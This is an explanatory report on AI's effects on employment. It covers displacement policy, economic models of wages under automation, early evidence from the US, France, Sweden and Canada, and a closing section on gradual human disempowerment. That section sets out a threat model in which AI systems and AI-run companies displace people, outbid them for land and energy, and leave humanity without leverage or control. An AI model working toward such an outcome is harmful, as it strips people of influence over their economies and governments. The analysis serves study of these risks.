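Leibenluft argues that most of the help should go to everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause. Trade Adjustment Assistance required workers to show that trade had caused their layoff, which kept many from getting help in time or at all. In the program's first six years, the government approved none of the 26 applications.

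The cause of a layoff would be even harder to establish with AI. If a firm buys AI software and loses a major client in the same month, then lays off ten people, nobody can say which of them lost their jobs to AI. Leibenluft also thinks it would be perverse to treat a well-paid professional displaced by AI much more generously than a low-wage worker laid off for another reason. He would add targeted support only for people who suffer unusual harm.

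The union-aligned Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* similarly calls for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI*, by contrast, favors targeted policies that governments can adjust over time, on the grounds that AI will affect some workers far more than others.

The record of Trade Adjustment Assistance supports Leibenluft's position on eligibility, since a program can't help people who can't prove they qualify. But people displaced by technology seem to lose more than other displaced workers, which may justify giving them more help. Wage insurance could meet both concerns, because it pays the most to people whose wages have fallen the furthest, and a government could offer it without asking why they lost their jobs.

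The economist Robert Litan has proposed versions of wage insurance since the 1980s. In the autumn of 2026, his *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* set out the details and costs of a related form of insurance against disruption from AI. The Hyman study gives some support to the claim that such insurance can be affordable, because it found that wage insurance pays for itself. But the program it studied was for people over 50, in a labor market where most of them could eventually find work. The costs could be much higher if AI made new jobs scarce, or if wages kept falling.

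Existing benefits may not be ready for a large shock either. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that benefit claims in 2026 did not rise in line with unemployment, which suggests that many people who lose their jobs do not get benefits.

In November 2026, Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argued against waiting to act until it is clear how many jobs AI will displace. Past delays support this argument. For example, the fund for communities hurt by the 1993 trade agreement took more than three years to start paying out, and by then some displaced workers had probably moved away or given up looking for work.

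Other proposals try to reduce the number of people who need help. Leibenluft proposes that governments encourage AI that assists workers and remove tax incentives for replacing workers. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* proposes a broad framework of "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts".

In *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (2026), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez proposes strengthening American unions by having them run a new system of unemployment benefits and retraining. Unions in Denmark and Sweden already have close ties to the funds that pay unemployment benefits. Laid-off workers in those countries lose relatively little, though the funds may not be the reason. Under his plan, people would come into contact with a union when they lost their jobs, and could organize even though they had no employer to bargain with.

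## Why has demand for human labor survived past automation, and could AI end it?

Demand for human labor has survived because machines have so far taken over only some kinds of work, while rising incomes and new occupations have created other work that people did better than machines. If AI could do all work, including any new work, most economic models imply that labor's share of income would fall toward zero. The models disagree about wages, which could rise, stagnate or collapse depending on how fast machines accumulate and what else is scarce.

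### Tasks lost and tasks gained

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a list of tasks that firms assign to people or machines. When a furniture factory buys a cutting machine, its woodcutters lose a task and less of each sale goes to wages (the displacement effect). But if the machine makes furniture much cheaper, customers buy more of it or spend the savings elsewhere, so firms need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. Technology can also create new tasks at which people have an advantage, such as programming the cutting machine (the reinstatement effect).

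In their model, new tasks always raise labor's share of income, and automation always lowers it. Workers' total income can still rise if output grows enough, but a steep fall in labor's share can outweigh rapid growth. Suppose output doubles from 100 to 200 while labor's share falls from 60 percent to 20 percent. Workers' total income then falls from 60 to 40, and output would have to triple to 300 to keep it at 60. If labor's share fell to 1 percent, output would have to grow sixtyfold.

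Automation is therefore most likely to hurt workers as a group when a machine is only slightly cheaper than they are, because it takes over their task but adds little output. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment in the three decades before their study to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement of workers in new tasks, and slower productivity growth.

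### New work since 1940

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) measured reinstatement more directly by linking the job titles that appeared in the United States over eight decades to census records. It found that most people now work in specialties that did not exist in 1940. Until 1980 most of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then it has been mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services.

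"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" compared the text of patents with descriptions of occupations to find out where new work comes from. A patent for a mail-sorting machine resembles what a mail clerk does, so it probably automates the job. A patent for a better solar panel resembles what a solar installer supplies, so it may give installers more to do. Patents like the one for solar panels led to new job titles and raised demand for workers in the occupation, while patents like the one for mail sorting reduced demand. New titles also appeared faster in occupations that gained customers as the population changed, and more slowly in those that lost business to Chinese imports.

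Automation patents have reduced demand for labor more strongly over the last four decades, but the increase in demand from patents that augment workers has not grown. Autor and colleagues tentatively conclude that automation may be outpacing augmentation.

A new job title does not always mean a new kind of work. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) points out that many white-collar professions could count as specialized versions of old ones, such as scribe or philosopher. The share of people in new specialties therefore measures how much work has changed, but not how much of the lost demand for labor the new work has replaced.

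Wages can also lag behind productivity for decades while the economy adjusts. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Profits took a growing share of national income. In Allen's account, the new technology needed a great deal of capital, which the high profits eventually provided. Wages caught up with productivity growth only after the middle of the nineteenth century, by which time many British workers had died or stopped working.

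New tasks helped people in the past because machines could not immediately do them. Korinek and Suh argue in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Writing prompts for an AI system, for example, involves deciding what you want, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. If machines could do each of these steps, they could do the new job from the start. Trammell and Korinek agree that new tasks could not protect workers once machines had every human ability, but add that forecasts that ignore new tasks may place that point too early.

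### Wages that rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh model an economy on its way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As technology improves, machines can do more of the tasks, starting with those that need the least computing. In the model, the economy needs some of every task, much as a restaurant needs both cooking and cleaning.

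At first, automation raises wages. Workers leave the simple tasks to machines and concentrate on the rest, which become more valuable as output grows. But as machines take over more tasks, there are eventually more workers than the remaining tasks require. Some workers then have to compete with machines, and everyone's pay falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

When this happens depends on how much capital there is. Let K/L be capital per worker, counted so that one unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one worker would, and let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do. Labor earns more than machines only as long as

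K/L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

With ten units of capital per worker, labor loses its advantage when machines can do 91 percent of tasks. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, where tasks depend strongly on each other, the wage starts at 1 with no automation, reaches about 2.4 when machines can do half the tasks, and peaks near 6.8 at about 82 percent. At 91 percent it is back to 1, about 85 percent below its peak, even though output is still growing and machines can't do the other 9 percent of tasks.

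That example keeps the amount of capital fixed. In practice people would invest in more machines, which would make labor scarce again, so the outcome depends on how fast automation advances relative to investment. Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios.

| Scenario | Assumption about tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Some tasks are always too complex for machines, which take over a constant fraction of the rest each year | They keep rising at about the pace of the past century |
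| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | They collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | They collapse sooner |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | They collapse, then recover once investment catches up |

The results of Korinek and Suh's model depend mainly on whether human work has a maximum complexity. They think it does because the brain's computing capacity is finite. But even without a maximum, automation that moves too fast can lower wages without ever reaching every task, as *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains in a summary of the model.

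How far wages would fall is much less certain. Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise robust, but they note that different versions of the model fit past data equally well yet imply different wages after full automation.

### A shrinking share of a growing economy

Trammell and Korinek's review is mainly about growth. At present, people have to build and run machines, so output can't grow much faster than people become more productive. If machines could replace people throughout production, they could also build more machines, and growth would speed up dramatically.

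Labor's share would then fall even if nobody's pay fell. Suppose people produce 60 units of output and machines produce 40, and neither depends on the other. After the machines' output has doubled five times, they produce 1,280 units and people still produce 60. Labor income is unchanged, but its share of the total has dropped from 60 percent to under 5 percent.

Wages could be higher than this. If people remain even slightly different from machines, having many more machines makes human work more valuable, just as immigrants with different skills can raise the total pay of the people already there. But wages could also be lower, for two reasons. Investors might move their money from equipment that helps workers to robots that replace them, as when a haulage company buys driverless trucks instead of better trucks for its drivers. Land or natural resources might also limit production, and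 people would then have to compete for those resources with a growing number of machines. Trammell and Korinek don't expect resources to stop growth soon, since resources account for less than 5 percent of income, but even a small resource constraint can hold wages down when machines are close substitutes for people.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages, though he also concludes that labor's share approaches zero. He assumes that AI can do any work with enough computing power, or compute, and that compute grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which people value but growth does not require. He suggests energy, logistics and science as possible bottlenecks, and gives hospitality and the arts as examples of supplementary work.

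In this model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, possibly alongside people. Pay then depends on the cost of the compute that could replace a person. If running an AI that does an engineer's job costs $80,000 a year, employers have no reason to pay the engineer more. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people, but only because they do it for less than the AI would cost. Wages stay above zero but stop growing with the economy, and nearly all income goes to the owners of compute.

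Restrepo nevertheless argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced everything the old way, they would earn what they used to earn, so in a competitive market the AI economy must pay them at least as much. The argument holds only if people and compute are the only scarce resources. If the workers in the zone also need land, they would have to outbid the AI economy for it. Restrepo replies that wages and land income together would still rise, but workers who own no land would receive none of the land income.

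Restrepo's guarantee is also limited because it compares wages with those in an economy that has no compute at all. In Korinek and Suh's example, the wage also ends no lower than it was before any automation, but it is far below its peak. Workers today already benefit from working alongside many machines, so their pay could fall a long way without contradicting Restrepo's result.

If compute is scarce, Restrepo expects firms to automate gradually and total wages to rise during the transition. If compute is plentiful and each advance in software immediately automates another task, he expects some workers to earn large temporary premiums while others suddenly lose much of their pay.

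### Work that machines can't do

All of these results change if AI remains unable to do some necessary work. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links, because the scarcest task limits how much the economy can produce. Their examples include looking after a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

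Under Jones and Tonetti's preferred assumption about how much tasks depend on each other, total output would rise by less than 20 percent if AI became infinitely productive at cognitive tasks that now account for a third of the economy. The other two thirds would limit the gain. If machines became infinitely productive at 95 percent of tasks, output would rise less than fourfold. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improved at the remaining 5 percent.

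In that case nearly all income would eventually go to labor. Machines would be so plentiful that they were worth almost nothing, while everyone would need the few things only people could do. If machines could do the last few tasks as well, all income would go to capital. Labor's long-run share of income can therefore depend on a very small part of the economy.

But a few remaining tasks are not enough to protect wages in the meantime. Under Korinek and Suh's condition, if people were needed for 5 percent of tasks, labor would be scarce only with more than 19 units of capital per worker. Both models also assume that workers can move freely to the remaining tasks. The displacement studies give little reason to expect this, since many people lose pay for years after a much smaller change of occupation. When Korinek and Suh allowed workers' skills to differ, a shrinking group of stars earned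 more and more while most workers became worse off.

The main dispute is over how long weak links will last. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) argues that much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers comes from how seriously economists take weak links. Jones and Tonetti base their forecasts on American data since 1950, but they had to ask ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call "heroic". Even good estimates of past automation would not show whether AI will eventually be able to care for a dementia patient. In an example from *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), computers can do the calculations but people must still decide which hypothesis to test. That bottleneck lasts only until AI can choose hypotheses well.

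### Work that people want from people

People might also keep jobs that machines could do, because customers prefer a person. Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, calls this part of the economy the relational sector. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he defined it as goods and services whose value depends partly on human involvement. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and crafts.

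Imas expects this sector to grow as AI makes other things cheap. In 1900 about 40 percent of American workers worked in farming, and now fewer than 2 percent do. Food became cheaper, people could eat only so much of it, and they spent the savings on other things. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, whom Imas cites, attribute more than three quarters of such shifts between industries to rising incomes. The top fifth of American households already spend about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, and the gap is wider for restaurants, entertainment and education.

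He also reports an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised a print's value by 44 percent if a human had made it, but by 21 percent if AI had. This suggests people value human work partly because it is hard to reproduce, though a taste for unique art may not carry over to haircuts or tutoring.

In a comment on Imas's essay, the economist Philip Trammell objected that we can learn little about the future by comparing rich and poor households today. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people are now hundreds of times richer, yet performers receive almost none of total spending. Trammell attributes this to people inventing other things to buy, and argues that AI would speed this up. Imas replies in the essay that artisans lost out because most households could afford only the cheaper factory goods, and that this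 may change once people have plenty of factory goods.

Trammell's objection is strong against the claim that labor will keep its present share, but Imas argues only that the share will stay well above zero. Even that depends on who has money to spend. If most people lost their wages and received nothing to replace them, the demand for therapists and tutors would have to come mainly from the owners of capital.

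Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer human workers if AI did the work far better. Few parents would refuse a much better AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. The preference seems more likely to last where audiences want to watch a person perform, as in sport or live music.

Some work might also stay human because society decides that it should. *What will remain for people to do* describes both moral and preference-based limits to automation. Korinek and Suh suggest that people might reserve jobs such as judge and priest for themselves. In their model, enough of these jobs can keep wages growing even when machines could do everything, though the jobs wouldn't necessarily give people much economic leverage.

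### What would tell these views apart?

Growth figures may not show for a long time whether machines will eventually do every task. In the simulation that Jones and Tonetti based on the whole private economy, growth reaches only about 2.5 percent a year by 2075. For the next 75 years, the growth path looks the same whether machines eventually do everything or can never do the last 3 percent of tasks. In a second simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth passes 6 percent by 2030. Growth that fast would be evidence against the slower forecast, but it would not show whether people will always be needed for some tasks.

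The effects could also be too small to notice at first. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three scenarios for the years to 2030. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

Rising wages would not be much reassurance, since in Korinek and Suh's model wages rise before they collapse. A more informative sign would be how pay changes in jobs that AI can't do, such as electrical work, as displaced workers move into them. If these jobs are scarce bottlenecks, their pay should hold steady or rise. If it falls, there are probably too many workers for the remaining tasks.

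In Restrepo's model, by contrast, once AI has taken over the hardest part of an occupation, pay there should follow the cost of the compute that could replace a worker. If accountants' pay fell whenever AI accounting became cheaper, that would support the model. If their pay kept growing with the economy, they would probably still be doing something that AI could not.

Average pay can be a misleading measure of demand for human labor because it leaves out people who no longer have a job. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) shows that total labor income can shrink while pay in the surviving jobs holds steady or rises. Total labor income is therefore a better measure.

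Imas's argument would gain support if people kept spending a large share of their income on human tutors, therapists and carers after AI versions became as good and much cheaper. Comparisons between rich and poor households can't show whether they would, for the reason Trammell gives.

How long people keep doing new kinds of work matters more than how many new job titles appear. The occupations that appeared after 1940 often lasted for decades, long enough for people to train and build careers in them. If AI could take over new tasks within a year or two, new kinds of work might keep appearing without creating lasting demand for people to do them.

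## What has AI done to employment so far?

By late 2026, AI had not visibly reduced total employment in the United States, France or Canada. It has probably made it harder for young Americans to get a first job in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Researchers still can't separate AI's effects from those of the pandemic and other recent changes.

### American payroll records

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million workers at American firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed the firms that appeared in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. It sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of how much of each occupation's work a language model could automate. The ratings don't measure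 whether employers actually use AI.

The study found no widespread job loss. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in these firms grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. In July 2025 this gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

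About half of the 19 percent gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that AI has eliminated a fifth of young people's jobs. The more exposed occupations employed 57 percent of these young workers in 2022, so an 11 percent fall there reduced young people's total employment by about 6 percent. Growth in the less exposed occupations offset about 4 points of that, leaving a net fall of 2 percent. Over the same period, employment of people aged 35 to 40 grew 11 percent.

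Two further findings suggest that AI contributed to the decline. Anthropic publishes data on how people use its model Claude, separating requests to do a task outright from requests for help with it. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to Claude, and showed no such pattern where they mainly ask for help. The decline was also steepest in the states that use Claude most.

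### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The most exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, which complicates the interpretation. Compared with the least exposed occupations, their employment of young workers rose by about 13 percentage points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom. But the boom was over by late 2022, and the decline continued for more than three years afterward.

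Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Exposed occupations employ more college graduates, and adjusting for this halved the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, from 18 points to 9. In the sample of firms followed only since 2021, the adjusted gap was 6 points, too small to distinguish from zero. If something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the adjusted figures are better. But AI may be especially good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

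Remote work is another possible explanation for weaker hiring of beginners, since firms may be reluctant to hire them when no colleagues will be working beside them. Lambert and Schindler, whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, found that the link between AI exposure and employment weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work. In the ADP data, the link remained after this adjustment.

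The gap between the most and least exposed occupations is also much smaller in national survey data, at about 2 points in the American Community Survey between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 points at ADP's firms. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly for education, health care and public administration. ADP's clients tend to be large, so some young people may have found work at smaller firms outside the sample. Applying the 19 percent to the whole country would therefore be a mistake.

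A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the group RAISE US gives a bleaker picture of office work. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs and would have had 33.4 million if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

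This seems to conflict with the growth in exposed occupations at ADP's firms. Two likely reasons are that the studies define their occupations differently and that the ADP sample includes only firms that stayed in the records throughout. Such firms tend to grow faster than average, so the ADP study may understate job losses.

The shortfall of 1.5 million jobs is no better a measure of AI's effect. The report's researchers calculated it by comparing employment with an old trend extended forward, so it includes the effects of everything that has changed since 2019. They mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree as possible causes.

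### France, Sweden and Canada

The pattern is similar in France. *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that since the end of 2022 permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in the occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively has not differed significantly from that at other firms.

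AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* reports on a study of Sweden's entire workforce from 2019 to June 2025. In the study, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations more exposed to AI fell 6.5 percent relative to less exposed occupations at the same employer. Comparing jobs within employers helps rule out struggling firms as the explanation. The researchers attribute the general fall in Swedish job advertisements mainly to a weak economy.

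The Canadian evidence suggests that AI is not the cause of weaker job growth. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a study for Statistics Canada by Mehdi and Frenette (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. Growth was weaker for young people, but also for people without a bachelor's degree, who tend to work in less exposed jobs (Academica, *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*).

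A newer Statistics Canada study, from November 2026, looked at hiring directly. MoneySense summarized its main conclusion in the headline *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Canadian youth unemployment also fell from 14.6 percent in September 2025 to 12.6 percent in July 2026 (Business Data Lab, 2026).

A general hiring slowdown could explain part of the American gap, because young people depend most on new hiring. It would not easily explain why the Swedish gap appears within individual employers, or why the American gap is largest where people hand whole tasks to AI. AI is therefore a plausible cause of part of the decline in those two countries, but nobody has a reliable estimate of its share.

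### People who were never hired

In both the American and French data, the change comes from reduced hiring. The Burning Glass researchers say the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place." Since 2022, young Americans in exposed occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and in France fewer contracts are ending.

A firm that needs ten fewer clerks can lay off ten people or leave ten vacancies unfilled. Demand for labor falls by the same amount either way, but only the layoffs count as displacement, so studies of mass layoffs miss the people who would have filled those vacancies. The usual method also compares workers' pay with what they earned before, which is impossible for someone looking for a first job.

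Much of the help for displaced workers also doesn't reach her, because wage insurance depends on a previous wage and unemployment benefits usually require a work history.

Jobs often disappear through reduced hiring. In American towns exposed to Chinese imports, more than half of the decline in manufacturing employment came from young people not entering the industry.

Low hiring also makes losing a job more harmful. In Canada in late 2025, layoffs were 9 percent below their 2017–2019 average and hiring was 22 percent below it, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. The Bank of Canada reports that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations are finding it increasingly hard to get another job. A California study cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

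The closest evidence on how long a bad start to a career lowers earnings comes from people who left college in a recession. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) followed Canadian men who graduated between the 1970s and the 1990s. When a recession raised unemployment by 5 percentage points, new graduates earned about 9 percent less at first than they otherwise would have. The gap halved within five years and disappeared after about ten.

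These graduates started at lower-paying employers and caught up by moving to better ones. Graduates whose college and subject usually led to high pay moved up quickly, but the loss in pay could be permanent for the least advantaged.

On average, a bad start to a career seems to do less lasting harm than losing a job after many years. Young people have not yet built up seniority or an unusually good match with an employer, so they have less to lose.

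But the graduates recovered after the recession ended, when better employers began hiring again and people with a few years' experience could apply. If AI keeps improving, the entry-level jobs may not come back, and graduates who missed them may lack the experience the next job requires. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

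Brynjolfsson and colleagues found faster job growth for experienced workers in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. Employers are hiring few beginners, and if they stop training them, they will later run short of workers with that knowledge. The shortage might lead them to hire beginners again or to automate the senior jobs.

Growth in less exposed occupations has replaced about two thirds of the jobs young people lost in occupations more exposed to AI. The ADP study counts jobs and does not follow individuals, so it cannot show whether a would-be programmer who became a sales assistant will catch up.

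Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three American presidents, argues that governments should focus on maintaining full employment rather than rely on cash payments to people who lose work. The recession study gives this view some support, because the graduates recovered by changing employers, which is easier when many employers are hiring.

### Who could adapt if layoffs came?

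*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) presents an index of how well workers in 356 occupations could cope with losing their jobs. The index is based on factors that affect how easily people change jobs, such as their savings, age, transferable skills and the size of their local labor market.

The quarter of workers most exposed to AI numbers 37.1 million. Of these, 26.5 million, or 71 percent, are in occupations that score above the median for capacity to adapt. Many are well-paid professionals. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce studied, combine high exposure with low capacity to adapt, and most of them hold clerical and administrative jobs. The remaining 4.5 million fall in between.

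The index is useful for deciding who would need help most, but it would be a poor guide to what happens if many occupations shrank at once. A worker with an above-median score is better placed than most others but might still not find a job.

Some of the advantages also depend on whether other employers are hiring. Suppose 100 bookkeepers lose their jobs in a city with 300 vacancies for similar office work. Their transferable skills will probably get most of them hired. Now suppose AI also replaces customer service staff and claims handlers, so 5,000 people are competing for 100 vacancies. The bookkeepers have the same skills and index score as before, but most of them will not find office work. Savings depend less on other employers, though they would have to cover a longer search.

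This is worth taking seriously because American men who were laid off in the past lost about twice as much when unemployment was high. Even in ordinary times, the index may predict poorly for individuals, since German workers' observable characteristics explained only a small part of the differences in their losses.

The workers who have to change jobs may also be different people from the well-prepared professionals. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report by the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations may need to change jobs over the next decade (range 6 to 16 million). More than 70 percent of the declining employment is in the bottom two fifths of the pay scale, largely in office support, retail and transportation. The growing jobs mostly pay more, but about 85 percent of them require a credential, and only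 one worker in seven could move with little or no retraining.

McKinsey expects the economy to create more jobs than automation replaces, so it is forecasting a difficult transition in a labor market that still needs people. Retraining for the growing jobs would help much less if AI learned to do those jobs too.

### The pace of AI and the pace of adjustment

AI is improving far faster than people can retrain. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that time horizons on its tasks, most of which involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours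 on a newer and harder set of tasks.

At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in one year and a hundredfold in two. Retraining under Trade Adjustment Assistance usually lasted two years, so a person choosing a course would have to guess what AI will be able to do when she finishes. The trend may slow, and an AI that can complete half of a set of well-defined software tasks is still far from being able to replace an employee who must be reliable and deal with customers.

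Businesses have adopted AI quickly but changed how they work more slowly. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 67 percent of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI. Only 31 percent of the users had seen productivity gains, or about one firm in five overall. The most common obstacle to greater use was a lack of suitable tasks, which 38 percent of firms cited.

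AI use varies between industries. *How AI is changing the workplace* (Liang 2026) reports that 35.9 percent of workers in Canada had used generative AI at work in the year before March 2026. The share was 65.6 percent in professional and technical services and 16.3 percent in hotels and restaurants.

This delay is one reason we can't yet tell from employment data how much work AI will displace. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that it is too early to determine the total effect, partly because firms' adoption is still modest. Most of the data also describe the effects of older models. When firms made hiring decisions in early 2025, for example, AI could handle tasks of about an hour.

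Slow adoption protects people who already have jobs, as it did the Victorian bootmakers. But it also leaves firms with a growing number of uses for AI that they have not yet tried. They could adopt these quickly in a recession, when they need to cut costs and laid-off workers have the most trouble finding other jobs. The French firms expect larger productivity gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment.

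## How could the loss of work lead to gradual human disempowerment?

If AI came to do most of the work, people would lose their wages, and companies and governments would no longer have one of their main reasons for treating people well. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose its influence in this way even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Tom Davidson, who has written the most detailed objection, thinks it more likely that most people would lose influence while a few kept it.

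### The argument step by step

Kulveit and colleagues argue from six premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
3. AI could replace most of that work and thought, and competition will push companies and governments to let it.
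4. The less these systems depend on people, the less influence people have over them.
5. Where these systems already reward things that harm people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
6. A loss of influence over one system makes it easier to lose influence over the others.

They conclude that people could lose the ability to command resources or affect what happens to them, perhaps so completely that they could not get food and shelter.

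People do the economy's work and spend the wages they earn from it. A woman can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work to earn money, and because she earns money from her own job. If AI did all these jobs, including hers, and nobody paid her, companies would have little reason to make anything she wanted.

Governments depend on people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army and police. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in January 2026 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, and AI-controlled weapons could remove that worry.

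Culture has had a similar limit, because ideas needed living people to spread them. A movement that persuaded its followers to stop eating would die out with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an idea after its human followers had died.

People could lose influence without anyone intending it. A company that requires human approval for every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Companies can copy an AI system in minutes but need years to train a human expert, and they must pay payroll taxes and provide safe working conditions only for human staff. Duvenaud also expects social pressure to use AI, because a hospital that lets a person operate will look reckless once AI surgeons are clearly safer. Competitive pressure seems weak so far, since most firms in the Banque de France survey had seen no productivity gains from AI.

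The fifth premise already has small-scale examples. Duvenaud mentions short online videos that viewers regret watching and that even their makers know are clickbait. Giving every video maker an obedient AI would not help, because makers who switched to something more worthwhile would still lose their audience.

People may also stop learning skills before AI can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. If a hospital expects AI to read X-rays in ten years, it has less reason to train radiologists now, and students have less reason to choose radiology. The shortage then gives the hospital another reason to buy the AI. If the forecast is wrong, the shortage can correct itself, since scarce radiologists can charge more and higher pay attracts students. But training takes years, so this works only if AI progress leaves enough time.

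### Why government payments may not solve the problem

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would shift the burden from the economy to the state, just when the state also needed its citizens less.

Suppose a woman earns $50,000 a year and pays $10,000 of it in tax. If she emigrates, her government loses $10,000 a year. But if AI has taken her job and the government pays her $40,000 a year, it saves that money when she leaves. She has lost some economic leverage over the government, which has gained leverage over her. The usual precedent is oil-rich states that fund themselves with rents instead of taxes.

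Duvenaud adds that if a government payment were people's only income, political campaigning would be their only way to get ahead. Groups would compete full time for larger payments. He expects governments to find this so disruptive that they would look for ways to reduce their citizens' power.

Kulveit and colleagues think most attempts to use one system to protect people from another carry a similar risk. A government that regulates AI-made culture to protect citizens gains power over what they read and watch. Companies can also use their profits to influence the governments that are supposed to restrain them, as tobacco companies did for decades.

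### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people remain rich but have less and less say in what the economy does. Most economic activity could end up serving non-human purposes, such as building data centers for AI systems to use. Kulveit and colleagues draw a cultural parallel with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and larger audiences but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live.

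In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is booming. This could happen if AI systems, or companies run by them, outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. For example, a family whose income doubled from $50,000 to $100,000 could no longer afford its housing, heating and food if their total cost rose from $25,000 to $110,000.

Relative disempowerment could turn into absolute disempowerment. When two groups bid for something in limited supply, the price depends on how much each can spend, so a group whose share of income keeps falling may lose access to land even while its income rises. Cheaper food and energy production would counteract this, and it is hard to say in advance which effect would be larger.

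### Losing the power to trade

Critch and Krueger (2020) described an earlier version of the economic argument in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They imagined companies that run without people, first in areas like finance and manufacturing and later in mining, oil drilling and forestry. If these companies could supply one another with everything they needed, they could sustain and expand an economy without humans, and humanity would lose its "trade leverage" over them.

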